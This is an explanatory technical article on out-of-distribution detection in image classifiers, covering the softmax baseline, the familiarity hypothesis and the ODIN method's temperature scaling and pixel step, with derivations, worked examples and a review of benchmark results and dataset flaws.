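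Hein and colleagues report that their digit network had a mean confidence of 99.1% on digits and 82.1% on handwritten letters, with an AUROC of 88.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on house numbers, with an AUROC of 85.0%. The FPR95 for house numbers was still 78.3%, so a decent AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector.

The same experiments help reconcile the baseline with the meaningless images of Nguyen and colleagues. On smoothed random noise, the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5% and an AUROC of 82.7%. Hein and colleagues then searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the pixel values that gave the highest confidence. Mean confidence rose to 100% and AUROC fell to 3.5%, so the altered noise almost always received higher confidence than real photographs. The baseline's ranking holds for images that were not selected for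 their scores, but it can reverse when images are chosen to produce high confidence.

### Changes that barely affect the classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested text and speech, where the baseline had its weakest results. They trained a network on newspaper articles to label each word's part of speech. AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The network's mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%. This may be partly because the detector scored each word separately, and many words are used the same way in weblogs and newspapers. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, AUROC was 75% when the unfamiliar posts came from five subjects left out of training.

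The speech experiments suggest that the score depends on how much a change impairs the classifier. In one, background noise more than doubled the errors of a network that transcribes speech sounds, and the baseline detected the noisy recordings with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. In the other, noise barely raised the error rate of a network that classifies short stretches of sound, from 29.7% on clean speech to 30.4% on distorted speech. The baseline's AUROCs there ranged from 68% to 94%, depending on the kind of noise. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the gap in AUROC may have other causes.

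For the second speech network, Hendrycks and Gimpel built another detector, which they call an abnormality module. A decoder reconstructs the input from the network's internal values, and additional layers learn to distinguish clean inputs from artificially distorted ones. The module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, although the test noises differed from those used in training. On the digit network, it raised AUROC for detecting notMNIST images from 87% to 100%. The network's internal values thus contained information about unfamiliarity that the softmax score discarded. Unlike the baseline, the module needs extra training and examples of abnormal inputs.

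### Strength and direction of the features

The two reasons that Pearce and colleagues give for the useful ranking, the placing of the decision boundaries in the last layer and the filtering by the layers before it, both appear in the formula for a logit. If z is the list of an image's features and w_i the list of weights for class i, then

logit of class i = ‖w_i‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_i

where ‖ ‖ means length and θ_i is the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. The length of z reflects how strongly the features respond. The cosine reflects how well their combination matches the class, with 1 for a perfect match.

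With evenly spread weights of length 1, and assuming that all the classes except the predicted one match equally badly, the score for K classes is approximately:

softmax score ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the angle for the predicted class. With ten classes, the formula gives the following scores:

| Length of z | cos θ | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
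| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Halving either quantity leaves the score above 0.96 but below that of a typical familiar image. The same combination of high confidence and useful ranking appears in the experiments.

Where the boundaries lie matters because a worse match can raise the score under some arrangements of the weights. Pearce and colleagues give an example with three classes whose weights point up, left and right. Features that point right get a score of 0.665. Turning them 26 degrees downward worsens the match with "right" but also moves them away from "up", and the score rises to 0.70. They prove that a worse match always lowers the score when the weights are evenly spread and there are two, three or very many classes.

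Pearce and colleagues suppose that deeper layers respond to larger and more specific patterns. If so, deeper networks should be better at filtering out unfamiliar features. They trained networks of different depths on images of either digits or clothing and used the other set as unfamiliar data. Accuracy soon levelled off as they added layers, but AUROC kept improving.

On this account, the baseline fails when an unfamiliar image produces strong features in a familiar combination. A network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. Digits look nothing like boots to a person, so visual similarity does not reliably predict which unfamiliar images the baseline will miss.

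### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Much as in the filtering account, an unknown object activates fewer of the features that favour any known class, which lowers its largest logit. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, while an image from the other four classes strongly activated only six.

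They also traced the fall in the logit to particular features. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, such as cats and buses. They identified the features that depend on the object by blurring the object in each familiar image and leaving the background sharp. In the unfamiliar image with the lowest top logit, object-dependent features lowered that logit by about 7.5 relative to a typical familiar image. Features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for 6.2 of that drop. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

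This evidence concerns the largest logit, and a fall in that logit lowers the softmax score only if the other logits fall by less. Still, the largest logit and the softmax score performed similarly in five tests by Dietterich and Guyer, with the softmax score's AUROC 0.5 to 3.3 points lower.

The hypothesis implies both false alarms and missed detections. A partly hidden known object shows fewer familiar features, so it may look unfamiliar to the detector. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. They also expect the detector to miss a new object next to a known one, because the known object still activates all its usual features. They expect it to miss images altered to raise a logit as well. They tested neither case, but the results of Hein and colleagues with altered noise support the second. The detector may also miss a new object that closely resembles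 a known class, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

If the problem is a lack of specific features, training on more classes should help. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as unfamiliar. They trained one network on the familiar classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. They used only the logits of the ten familiar classes from each network, and the extra training classes raised AUROC from 76% to 89%.

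*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers a related explanation, that a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For cross-entropy loss with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each class, which gives a low softmax score. If 95% of the training images belonged to one class, the guess would have a confidence of 95% and the baseline would fail. Confidence also doesn't always fall with distance from the training data. In the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, the CIFAR-100 network was more confident on pure noise (77%) than on photographs of scenes (56%).

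## How ODIN works

ODIN, short for "Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks", uses the same trained network as the baseline and also applies a threshold to the softmax score. Before applying the threshold, it divides the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. In the first version of the ODIN paper, *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) report that the two changes together widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

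### The procedure

With a temperature T, the probability of class j becomes

p_j(x; T) = exp(z_j/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

The softmax score S(x; T) is the largest of these probabilities. Training uses T = 1, which gives the ordinary softmax score. The detector has three settings, namely T, the step size ε and the threshold δ, and it handles each image x as follows:

1. Run x through the network to get its logits (a forward pass).
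2. Divide the logits by T and apply the softmax. The largest probability is S(x; T).
3. Work backward through the network to find the gradient of log S(x; T), which is its slope with respect to every pixel value (a backward pass).
4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score. The result is a new image, x̃.
5. Run x̃ through the network and compute S(x̃; T).
6. Accept the image as familiar if S(x̃; T) > δ, and reject it otherwise.

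Liang and colleagues write the fourth step as

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ log S(x; T))

where ∇ stands for the gradient and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The two minus signs cancel, because the sign of −a is the opposite of the sign of a. The formula therefore means the same as

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The longer form follows the usual way to lower a loss, which is to subtract a multiple of its slope. Here the loss is −log S(x; T), the predicted-label loss at temperature T. ODIN lowers it by changing the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

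If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical ε of 0.0014 changes each pixel by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so an ordinary image file could not store the altered image exactly.

The step adapts an attack on image classifiers by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The attacker computes the loss with the true label and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises it, so that the network misclassifies an image that looks unchanged to a person. ODIN instead uses the predicted label and shifts every pixel to lower the loss, which makes the network more confident in the class it already predicted. For an unfamiliar image that class is always wrong, so the step raises confidence in a wrong answer. The step helps detection only if it raises the scores of familiar images more.

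The baseline needs one forward pass per image, while ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass. ODIN also needs the image itself. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) compares ODIN with ten other scores, which it computes from stored features, but it needs the original images to compute ODIN. If ε is zero, ODIN needs only one forward pass, like the baseline.

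### What a high temperature does

The temperature never changes an image's predicted class, but with more than two classes it can change which of two images has the higher score.

To see how, let g_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the top logit gives

1/S(x; T) = 1 + the sum of exp(−g_j/T) over the other K − 1 classes

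When T is large, every g_j/T is small, and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u + u²/2 for small u. Substituting this into the sum gives

1/S(x; T) ≈ K − ((K − 1)/T) · (U1 − U2/(2T))

Here U1 is the mean of the gaps and U2 is the mean of their squares. Because of the leading K, all scores are close to 1/K at a high temperature. The order of the images depends on the last bracket, where a large U1 raises the score and a large U2 lowers it. U2 equals U1 squared plus the variance of the gaps, so if two images have the same mean gap, the one whose remaining logits are more spread out has the larger U2 and the lower score. This effect shrinks as T grows.

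A short proof confirms that only U1 matters in the end. For any u that is zero or positive, exp(−u) lies between 1 − u and 1 − u + u²/2. It follows that

U1 − U2/(2T) ≤ T · (K − 1/S(x; T))/(K − 1) ≤ U1

The middle expression rises whenever the score rises, so it ranks images in the same order. As T grows, the left side approaches U1, and so must the middle expression. If image A has a larger U1 than image B, A is therefore certain to score higher once T exceeds A's U2 divided by twice the difference in U1.

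Suppose a network with four classes outputs the logits (10, 8, 0, 0) for a familiar image and (6, 2, 2, 2) for an unfamiliar one. The familiar image's largest logit exceeds the others by 2, 10 and 10, so U1, the mean of these gaps, is about 7.3, and U2, the mean of their squares, is 68. The unfamiliar image has three gaps of 4, so its U1 is 4 and its U2 is 16.

| Temperature | Score of familiar image | Score of unfamiliar image |
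|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 1,000 | 0.2514 | 0.2508 |

At T = 1 the order is wrong, because the unfamiliar image scores higher than the familiar one. The familiar image loses 12% of its probability to the runner-up class, as might happen with a truck that looks a little like a car. Its last two classes are 10 logits behind the winner, much further than any class of the unfamiliar image, but this barely raises its score. The exponentials of −10 and −4 are 0.00005 and 0.018, both small beside the 0.135 that the runner-up contributes. At a high temperature every gap counts in proportion to its size, so the two distant classes outweigh the close one. The proof guarantees the right order for any T above about 10, but in this example the order changes at about 1.9.

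The example reflects a pattern that Liang and colleagues observed in their networks. On familiar images, the second-largest logit tended to stand out from the rest, while the top two were less clearly separated from each other. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, describe the same pattern in classifiers that sort users' requests to a chatbot. Their explanation is that a familiar request resembles one or more neighbouring classes and differs sharply from the others, so the classifier assigns those neighbours some of the confidence that would otherwise go to the request's own class.

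They also prove a theorem about such cases. If two inputs have equal softmax scores at T = 1 and the remaining logits of the first are more uneven, the first scores at least as high at any T above 1. Suppose both inputs score 0.893, so the exponentials of their negative gaps add up to 0.12. In the first input, one class contributes nearly all of that, and in the second, three classes contribute 0.04 each. A temperature of 2 replaces each contribution with its square root. The sums become 0.35 and 0.60, and the scores become 0.74 and 0.63. For a given total, the sum of the square roots is largest when the parts are equal, and the same holds for every other temperature above 1. This proves the result when one input's contributions are perfectly even, as here. When both are uneven, the result depends on how unevenness is measured, which the theorem does not define precisely.

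The inequality above also explains why raising T eventually stops helping. If no gap exceeds 20, U2 is at most 400, so U2/(2T) is at most 0.2 at T = 1,000. Raising T further then cannot change the order of any two images whose U1 differs by more than 0.2. Liang and colleagues found that the ROC curve improved with T, but by less and less as T approached 1,000.

Scores such as 0.2514 and 0.2508 are no longer meaningful as probabilities. A threshold of 0.251 would separate the two images in the example, but an operator has to set it to several decimal places.

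In *ATS*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues argue that a fixed temperature does not carry over well from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, so they compute a separate temperature for each image.

### The loss against a uniform label

The predicted-label loss replaces the missing true label with the network's own choice. Another substitute is a uniform label, which gives every class a weight of 1/K. The cross-entropy loss against it is the average of −log p_j over all classes, and the softmax formula reduces this to

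uniform-label loss = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − mean logit

A high uniform-label loss suggests a familiar image, whereas for an ordinary loss a low value does. The uniform-label loss is the average of −log p_j over all classes. When a network strongly favours one class, it gives the others probabilities close to zero, and each of those adds a large term to the average. In the four-class example, the uniform-label loss at T = 1 is 5.63 for the familiar image and 3.05 for the unfamiliar one. The predicted-label loss is 0.13 for the familiar image and 0.05 for the unfamiliar one, so it wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar.

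Adding and subtracting the top logit shows how the two losses are related:

uniform-label loss = (top logit − mean logit) + predicted-label loss

Liang and colleagues call the term in brackets the average margin. It equals U1 multiplied by (K − 1)/K, so both rank images in the same order. At a very high temperature and without a pixel step, ODIN therefore ranks images by the uniform-label loss minus the predicted-label loss.

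The uniform-label loss is the average margin (the top logit minus the mean logit) plus the negative log of the highest softmax probability. The second term is usually much smaller. It never exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes, and it is close to zero on confident predictions. ODIN's ranking at a high temperature therefore nearly matches the ranking by uniform-label loss, and the two can disagree only about images whose average margins differ by less than log K. For example, an image with logits (6, 5.6, 0.6, 0.6) has an average margin of 2.8 and a uniform-label loss of 3.3, while the unfamiliar image with logits (6, 2, 2, 2) has a margin of 3.0 and a loss of 3.05. The second image would rank as more familiar under ODIN but less familiar under the uniform-label loss, because splitting probability between the top two classes raises the first image's loss.

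The average margin also preserves differences in logit size that the softmax score compresses near 1. Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller logits, and the margin still reflects this when a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have softmax scores close to 1.

The uniform-label loss can be used as a detector by itself. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) tested it on an ImageNet classifier, using a divergence that differs from the loss only by a constant. They found that it performed clearly worse than their own score, which measures how steeply the same loss changes with the network's weights. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector from the gaps between logits, without softmax.

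### What the pixel step adds

A small change to an image changes log S by approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times its slope. ODIN changes every value by ε in the direction of its slope, so each product is ε times the size of the slope. Adding them up gives

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values. To this approximation, no other change that moves each pixel value by at most ε can raise the score more.

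Suppose two images both have a softmax score of 0.80 at T = 1, so the baseline cannot separate them. With ε = 0.0014, if the 1-norm of the gradient is 100 for the first image and 40 for the second, log S rises by 0.14 and 0.056, and the scores rise to about 0.92 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 now separates the images. The predicted-label loss starts at 0.22 for both and falls to 0.08 for the first and 0.17 for the second. ODIN thus uses both the level of this loss and how fast it can be lowered.

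A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a gradient with an L1 norm of 100 has an average absolute slope of only about 0.03. The step works because thousands of slight changes all push the score in the same direction and their effects add up, which is also what makes adversarial attacks possible.

The approximation holds only for small steps. With a gradient norm of 200, it would raise a score of 0.80 to 1.06, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Liang and colleagues found that an ε of 0.008, several times the usual size, made their detector worse, which they attribute to the terms the approximation leaves out.

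At a high temperature the formula becomes simpler still. The gradient of log S is an average of the slopes of all the gaps, weighted by the class probabilities and divided by T. Since all the probabilities are then close to 1/K, this is the slope of the average margin divided by T. Combining it with the result for temperature, ODIN ranks images approximately by

average margin + ε · ‖gradient of the average margin‖₁

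T drops out because it divides both terms equally. The step size determines how much the gradient counts. With ε = 0.0014, a gradient norm of 1,000 adds 1.4 logits. Suppose a familiar image has a margin of 5.0 and a gradient norm of 1,000, and an unfamiliar one has a margin of 5.5 and a norm of 400. The sums are 6.4 and 6.1, so the step ranks the familiar image higher, which temperature alone would not do. With ε = 0.008, the gradient terms would be 8.0 and 3.2, larger than most differences in margin between images. Too large a step would therefore make the gradient outweigh the margin, even if the approximation still held.

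The temperature also affects the size of the gradient. At T = 1, the classes other than the predicted one have a total weight of 1 − S, where S is the softmax score. If an image has a score of 0.99, its gradient is at most a hundredth as steep as the steepest gap between the top logit and another. A score that is already very high can therefore rise only a little, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels.

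For example, suppose a two-class network gives a familiar image a softmax score of 0.99 and an unfamiliar one 0.70 at T = 1. Suppose also that the gradient of the gap between the two logits has a norm of 1,000 for the familiar image and 400 for the unfamiliar one. An ε of 0.0014 then widens the gap by 1.4 for the familiar image and 0.56 for the unfamiliar one.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
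|---|---|---|
| Fall in predicted-label loss at T = 1 | 0.008 | 0.138 |
| Fall in predicted-label loss at T = 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

The unfamiliar image's score rises more than the familiar image's at T = 1 but less at T = 1,000, although the pixels and the gaps change by the same amounts in both rows. With two classes, the final ranking of the images is the same at either temperature because the score always rises with the gap. With more classes, the weights can change both the direction of the step and the final ranking. Two researchers who measure how much a score changes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network if they use different temperatures.

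### What the proofs assume

The expansion in U1 and U2 and the first-order gain hold mathematically for any image, familiar or not, so they don't imply that familiar images will score higher. If the familiar image in the four-class example had the logits (6, 2, 2, 2) and the unfamiliar one (10, 8, 0, 0), the softmax score would rank them correctly at T = 1, but a high temperature would reverse the order. ODIN works only if familiar images have larger average margins and larger gradients than unfamiliar ones.

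The first version of the ODIN paper contains two theorems that are meant to show better detection under "mild conditions" (the abstract's phrase). The first theorem, about temperature, uses the second-largest logit's average lead over all the logits except the top one. It assumes that this average exceeds some number λ1 for every familiar image and stays below a smaller number λ2 for every unfamiliar one. If λ1 − λ2 is greater than 2 log(K − 1), which is 4.4 for ten classes and 9.2 for a hundred, then a high enough temperature gives a detection error no larger than the baseline's.

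The two images in the four-class example meet this condition, since their averages are 5.3 and 0 and the required difference is 2.2. The condition is a strong one for whole collections of images, because if every familiar image were above λ1 and every unfamiliar one below λ2, a detector that thresholded this average would never make a mistake and ODIN would be unnecessary. The theorem guarantees only that a high temperature does no harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their experiments for evidence of an improvement.

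According to the second theorem, a suitable pixel step strictly reduces the error. The theorem keeps the first theorem's assumptions and adds several others, including a minimum gap between the top two logits of every image, which ensures that a small enough step never changes the predicted class. Most importantly, it assumes that the average gradient norm is larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern that most needs explaining. The range for ε lies between a constant divided by the square of the number of pixel values and another constant divided by the number of pixel values. This range also depends on quantities that nobody knows before seeing the unfamiliar images.

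The case for ODIN therefore depends on measurements of real networks. Liang and colleagues plotted the average margins of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they separated CIFAR-10 images well from the other collections. They also compared gradient norms at a high temperature. Most unfamiliar collections had smaller norms than CIFAR-10, but patches cropped from LSUN scene images did not. When the researchers searched for the best step size for those patches, they found it was zero, as the first-order formula suggests.

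*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found more exceptions when it varied the step size for ODIN and two other detectors. A certain step size improved detection when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but no step size did better than zero when they came from LSUN, TinyImageNet or another collection, STL-10. Larger steps also made all three detectors worse at finding the classifier's own mistakes on familiar images in the house-number test. This is plausible because the step raises confidence in the predicted class whether or not it is correct. Because the best step size depends on the unfamiliar images, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the method so that it can be tuned without them.

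Two later papers report the opposite of the pattern ODIN relies on. Huang and colleagues measured how steeply the predicted-label loss changes with the last layer's weights. They found smaller gradients on familiar images, which they explain by training having already brought the loss on those images close to its minimum. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the same perturbation shifts the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. Its method therefore changes the pixels to lower the score, so that it doesn't increase false confidence.

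These findings do not necessarily contradict ODIN's. Huang and colleagues took gradients with respect to weights, and at T = 1 the factor 1 − S makes gradients of the predicted-label loss small on confident images, as in the two-class table. ODIN's comparison takes gradients with respect to pixels, at a temperature where that factor has almost no effect. But the 2025 paper also reports larger shifts for scores computed directly from the logits, which the factor does not shrink, so temperature may not account for the whole difference. It is safest to treat larger gradients on familiar images as a property of particular networks and image collections.

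Both of ODIN's changes can fail at once when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a known class. Suppose a network has learned to recognise apples but not red peppers, and it produces very similar logits for a picture of each. The average margins of the two pictures are then almost equal, so ODIN could distinguish them only if their gradients differed.

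## How ODIN was tested, 2017 to 2020

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found large improvements over the softmax baseline. Over the next three years, other researchers repeated the tests with different networks and image sets, and relied less on the unfamiliar images to choose ODIN's settings.

### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues mainly tested ODIN on two kinds of network. Their DenseNet has 100 layers and feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. Wide ResNet-28-10 has 28 much wider layers. The Wide ResNet had lower error rates, at 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.8% and 22.4% for DenseNet.

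The unfamiliar images came in seven sets. TinyImageNet and LSUN each supplied two, one of random patches of 32 by 32 pixels ("cropped") and one of whole images shrunk to that size ("resized"). The fifth set was iSUN, 8,925 photographs of scenes, also resized. The last two were noise, with every colour value drawn independently from a uniform distribution in one set and a normal (Gaussian) distribution in the other.

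The researchers held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set to choose the temperature T and the step size ε. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images, and tested the detector on the rest. Each unfamiliar set therefore had its own settings, chosen with images from that set. One of the 210 combinations, T = 1 with ε = 0, is the softmax baseline, so ODIN could have a higher FPR95 than the baseline only if the held-out images happened to differ from the rest.

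The table gives FPR95 in percent, first for the baseline and then for ODIN.

| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
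| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% cited in the paper's abstract is among the best results for photographs. On the same test with the Wide ResNet, ODIN still accepted 23.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, more than five times as many, although the two networks' baselines differ by only four points. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ODIN still accepted about half of the resized photographs.

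ODIN also looks best on FPR95, because its tuning minimised that metric. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised AUROC against cropped TinyImageNet only from 92.9% to 94.2%. Against resized TinyImageNet, AUPR with familiar images as positives fell from 89.7% to 89.0%.

ODIN had little room to improve on the baseline for handwritten digits. The baseline's FPR95 was practically zero against four of the five other sets. Against the fifth, notMNIST letters, it was 10.3%, which ODIN lowered to 8.7%. The baseline's AUROC on those letters was 97.2%, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 85% for a network of the same design. Evidently, detection results can differ a good deal even between networks that share a design.

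Some of the familiar images that ODIN rejects are ones the classifier would have got wrong anyway. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, DenseNet classified 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

### Temperature and pixel step apart

Liang and colleagues varied ODIN's settings one at a time. Raising the temperature T alone improved detection, but the gain levelled off at a T of about 100. Adding a suitable pixel step lowered the error further on most datasets.

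Two other results in the paper roughly separate the effect of temperature from that of the input perturbation. The best step size for CIFAR-10 against cropped LSUN was zero, so the improvement on that set comes from temperature alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers applied the settings chosen on one unfamiliar set to all the others. If the step size chosen on cropped LSUN was again zero, the results with those settings show how temperature alone performs on the other sets. The figures are FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

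| Network and unfamiliar images | Baseline | Temperature only | Temperature and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, resized TinyImageNet | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| DenseNet, iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| DenseNet, cropped LSUN | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Wide ResNet, resized TinyImageNet | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| Wide ResNet, iSUN | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet, cropped LSUN | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 to 31.3 |

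Temperature scaling accounts for 26 of the 33 points ODIN gains on resized TinyImageNet with DenseNet, and 13 of the 20 it gains with the Wide ResNet. Perturbing the input halves the remaining error on DenseNet for TinyImageNet and iSUN, but makes cropped LSUN harder to detect on both networks.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning ODIN on Gaussian noise gave T = 1 and a step size of 0.0028. With these settings, FPR95 fell from 95.4% to 0.2%. At T = 1, ODIN is a threshold on the ordinary predicted-label loss, measured after the image has been slightly changed, so the improvement came entirely from that change.

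### Unfamiliar images from the same collection

ODIN helped much less when the familiar and unfamiliar images came from closely related collections. Liang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in both directions. They also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar data. These are the results on DenseNet:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, ODIN |
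|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| 80 CIFAR-100 classes | The other 20 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| 80 CIFAR-100 classes | Resized TinyImageNet | 84.4 | 46.3 | 76.8 | 91.7 |

The last two rows come from one network. For the baseline, the 20 left-out classes and the resized TinyImageNet pictures were equally hard to detect. ODIN lowered the error by 38 points on the TinyImageNet pictures but by only 3 on the left-out classes, even though the researchers tuned it on 1,000 examples of each. For the left-out classes, the best settings in tuning were T = 1 and the smallest available step, so no higher temperature on the grid did better. T = 1 was also best for the two Wide ResNets the researchers tried, where ODIN improved on the baseline by only two to four points.

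Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar each collection is to the familiar images. They measured this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how alike images are within each of two collections and between them, and is larger when the collections differ more. The discrepancy from the 80 familiar classes was 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet, 0.095 for resized TinyImageNet and 0.057 for the 20 left-out classes. Detection generally got worse as the discrepancy shrank.

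Similar content may be only part of the explanation. The 20 left-out classes come from the same collection as the 80 familiar ones, so the same people had shrunk and stored all the pictures in the same way. The TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures were processed differently, and a network can respond to traces of that processing as well as to the objects in a picture.

### Black frames and jagged edges

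One such trace was a visible black frame, two pixels wide, around every cropped picture in the files released with ODIN. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) reported it in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. The pictures measure 36 by 36 pixels instead of 32 by 32, which suggests a mistake. Many later papers used the same files.

Techapanurak and colleagues trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-100, ran the detectors on the pictures with and without the frame, and averaged the results across the five networks. Removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.5% to 88.5% on cropped TinyImageNet and from 94.7% to 87.9% on cropped LSUN. The baseline's AUROC fell by about four points on each dataset.

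Their accuracy figures imply that removing the frame raised ODIN's FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet from about 25% to 48%, compared with about 46% on the resized version. Without the frame, then, the cropped pictures were no easier to detect than the resized ones. The original DenseNet results for CIFAR-100 had a large gap, with an FPR95 of 17.3% for cropped pictures and 44.3% for resized ones. The frame is a simpler explanation for much of that gap than the one Liang and colleagues suggested, which was that cropped pictures differ more from CIFAR-100 because they show only local detail.

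The resized pictures have a less obvious flaw called aliasing, in which fine textures and slanted edges turn into jagged or speckled patterns. It happens when a picture is shrunk from 256 pixels across to 32 by nearest-neighbour interpolation, the quickest method, which keeps only one pixel in eight along each side. Better methods blend neighbouring pixels before discarding any.

*CSI* (2020), which introduced another detector, reports that the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets contain artificial noise from faulty image operations. Because of this noise, a score that measures only how smooth a picture is, without using a classifier, can detect images from these sets. The same score failed on corrected versions that the paper made with a standard resizing function. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared several ways of shrinking LSUN pictures and found that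 nearest-neighbour interpolation came closest to the standard resized set. It also produced unusually low false positive rates for existing detectors. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes the same problem with linear interpolation, which blends only the nearest pixels, and switches to a more careful method.

These comparisons make ODIN's large gains on resized photographs weaker evidence that it recognises new classes, especially since its gains on the 20 left-out classes were small. They don't isolate how much of ODIN's original gain came from aliasing. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still includes resized LSUN and iSUN among its test sets for CIFAR classifiers.

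### Whether the tuning set matters

One objection to ODIN is that nobody can hold out 1,000 examples of unforeseen images for tuning. Liang and colleagues respond that the choice of unfamiliar images "appears to be unimportant", citing the experiment in which they tuned on one set and tested on the others.

For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets, including both kinds of noise, gave identical results on every test set. Settings chosen on the seventh, cropped LSUN, roughly doubled ODIN's FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet, from 7.5% to 14.9%, and on iSUN, from 6.3% to 12.6%. On the Wide ResNet, settings chosen on resized TinyImageNet lowered FPR95 on cropped LSUN only from the baseline's 35.0% to 31.3%, while settings chosen on cropped LSUN itself lowered it to 21.8%. Still, no choice of tuning set made ODIN worse than the baseline.

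The experiment covered only CIFAR-10 and the seven original sets. The best settings varied more with CIFAR-100. On DenseNet, the best step size ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best temperature was T = 1 for the noise sets and T = 1,000 for the photographs. Someone who tuned on noise would therefore have used no temperature scaling on photographs.

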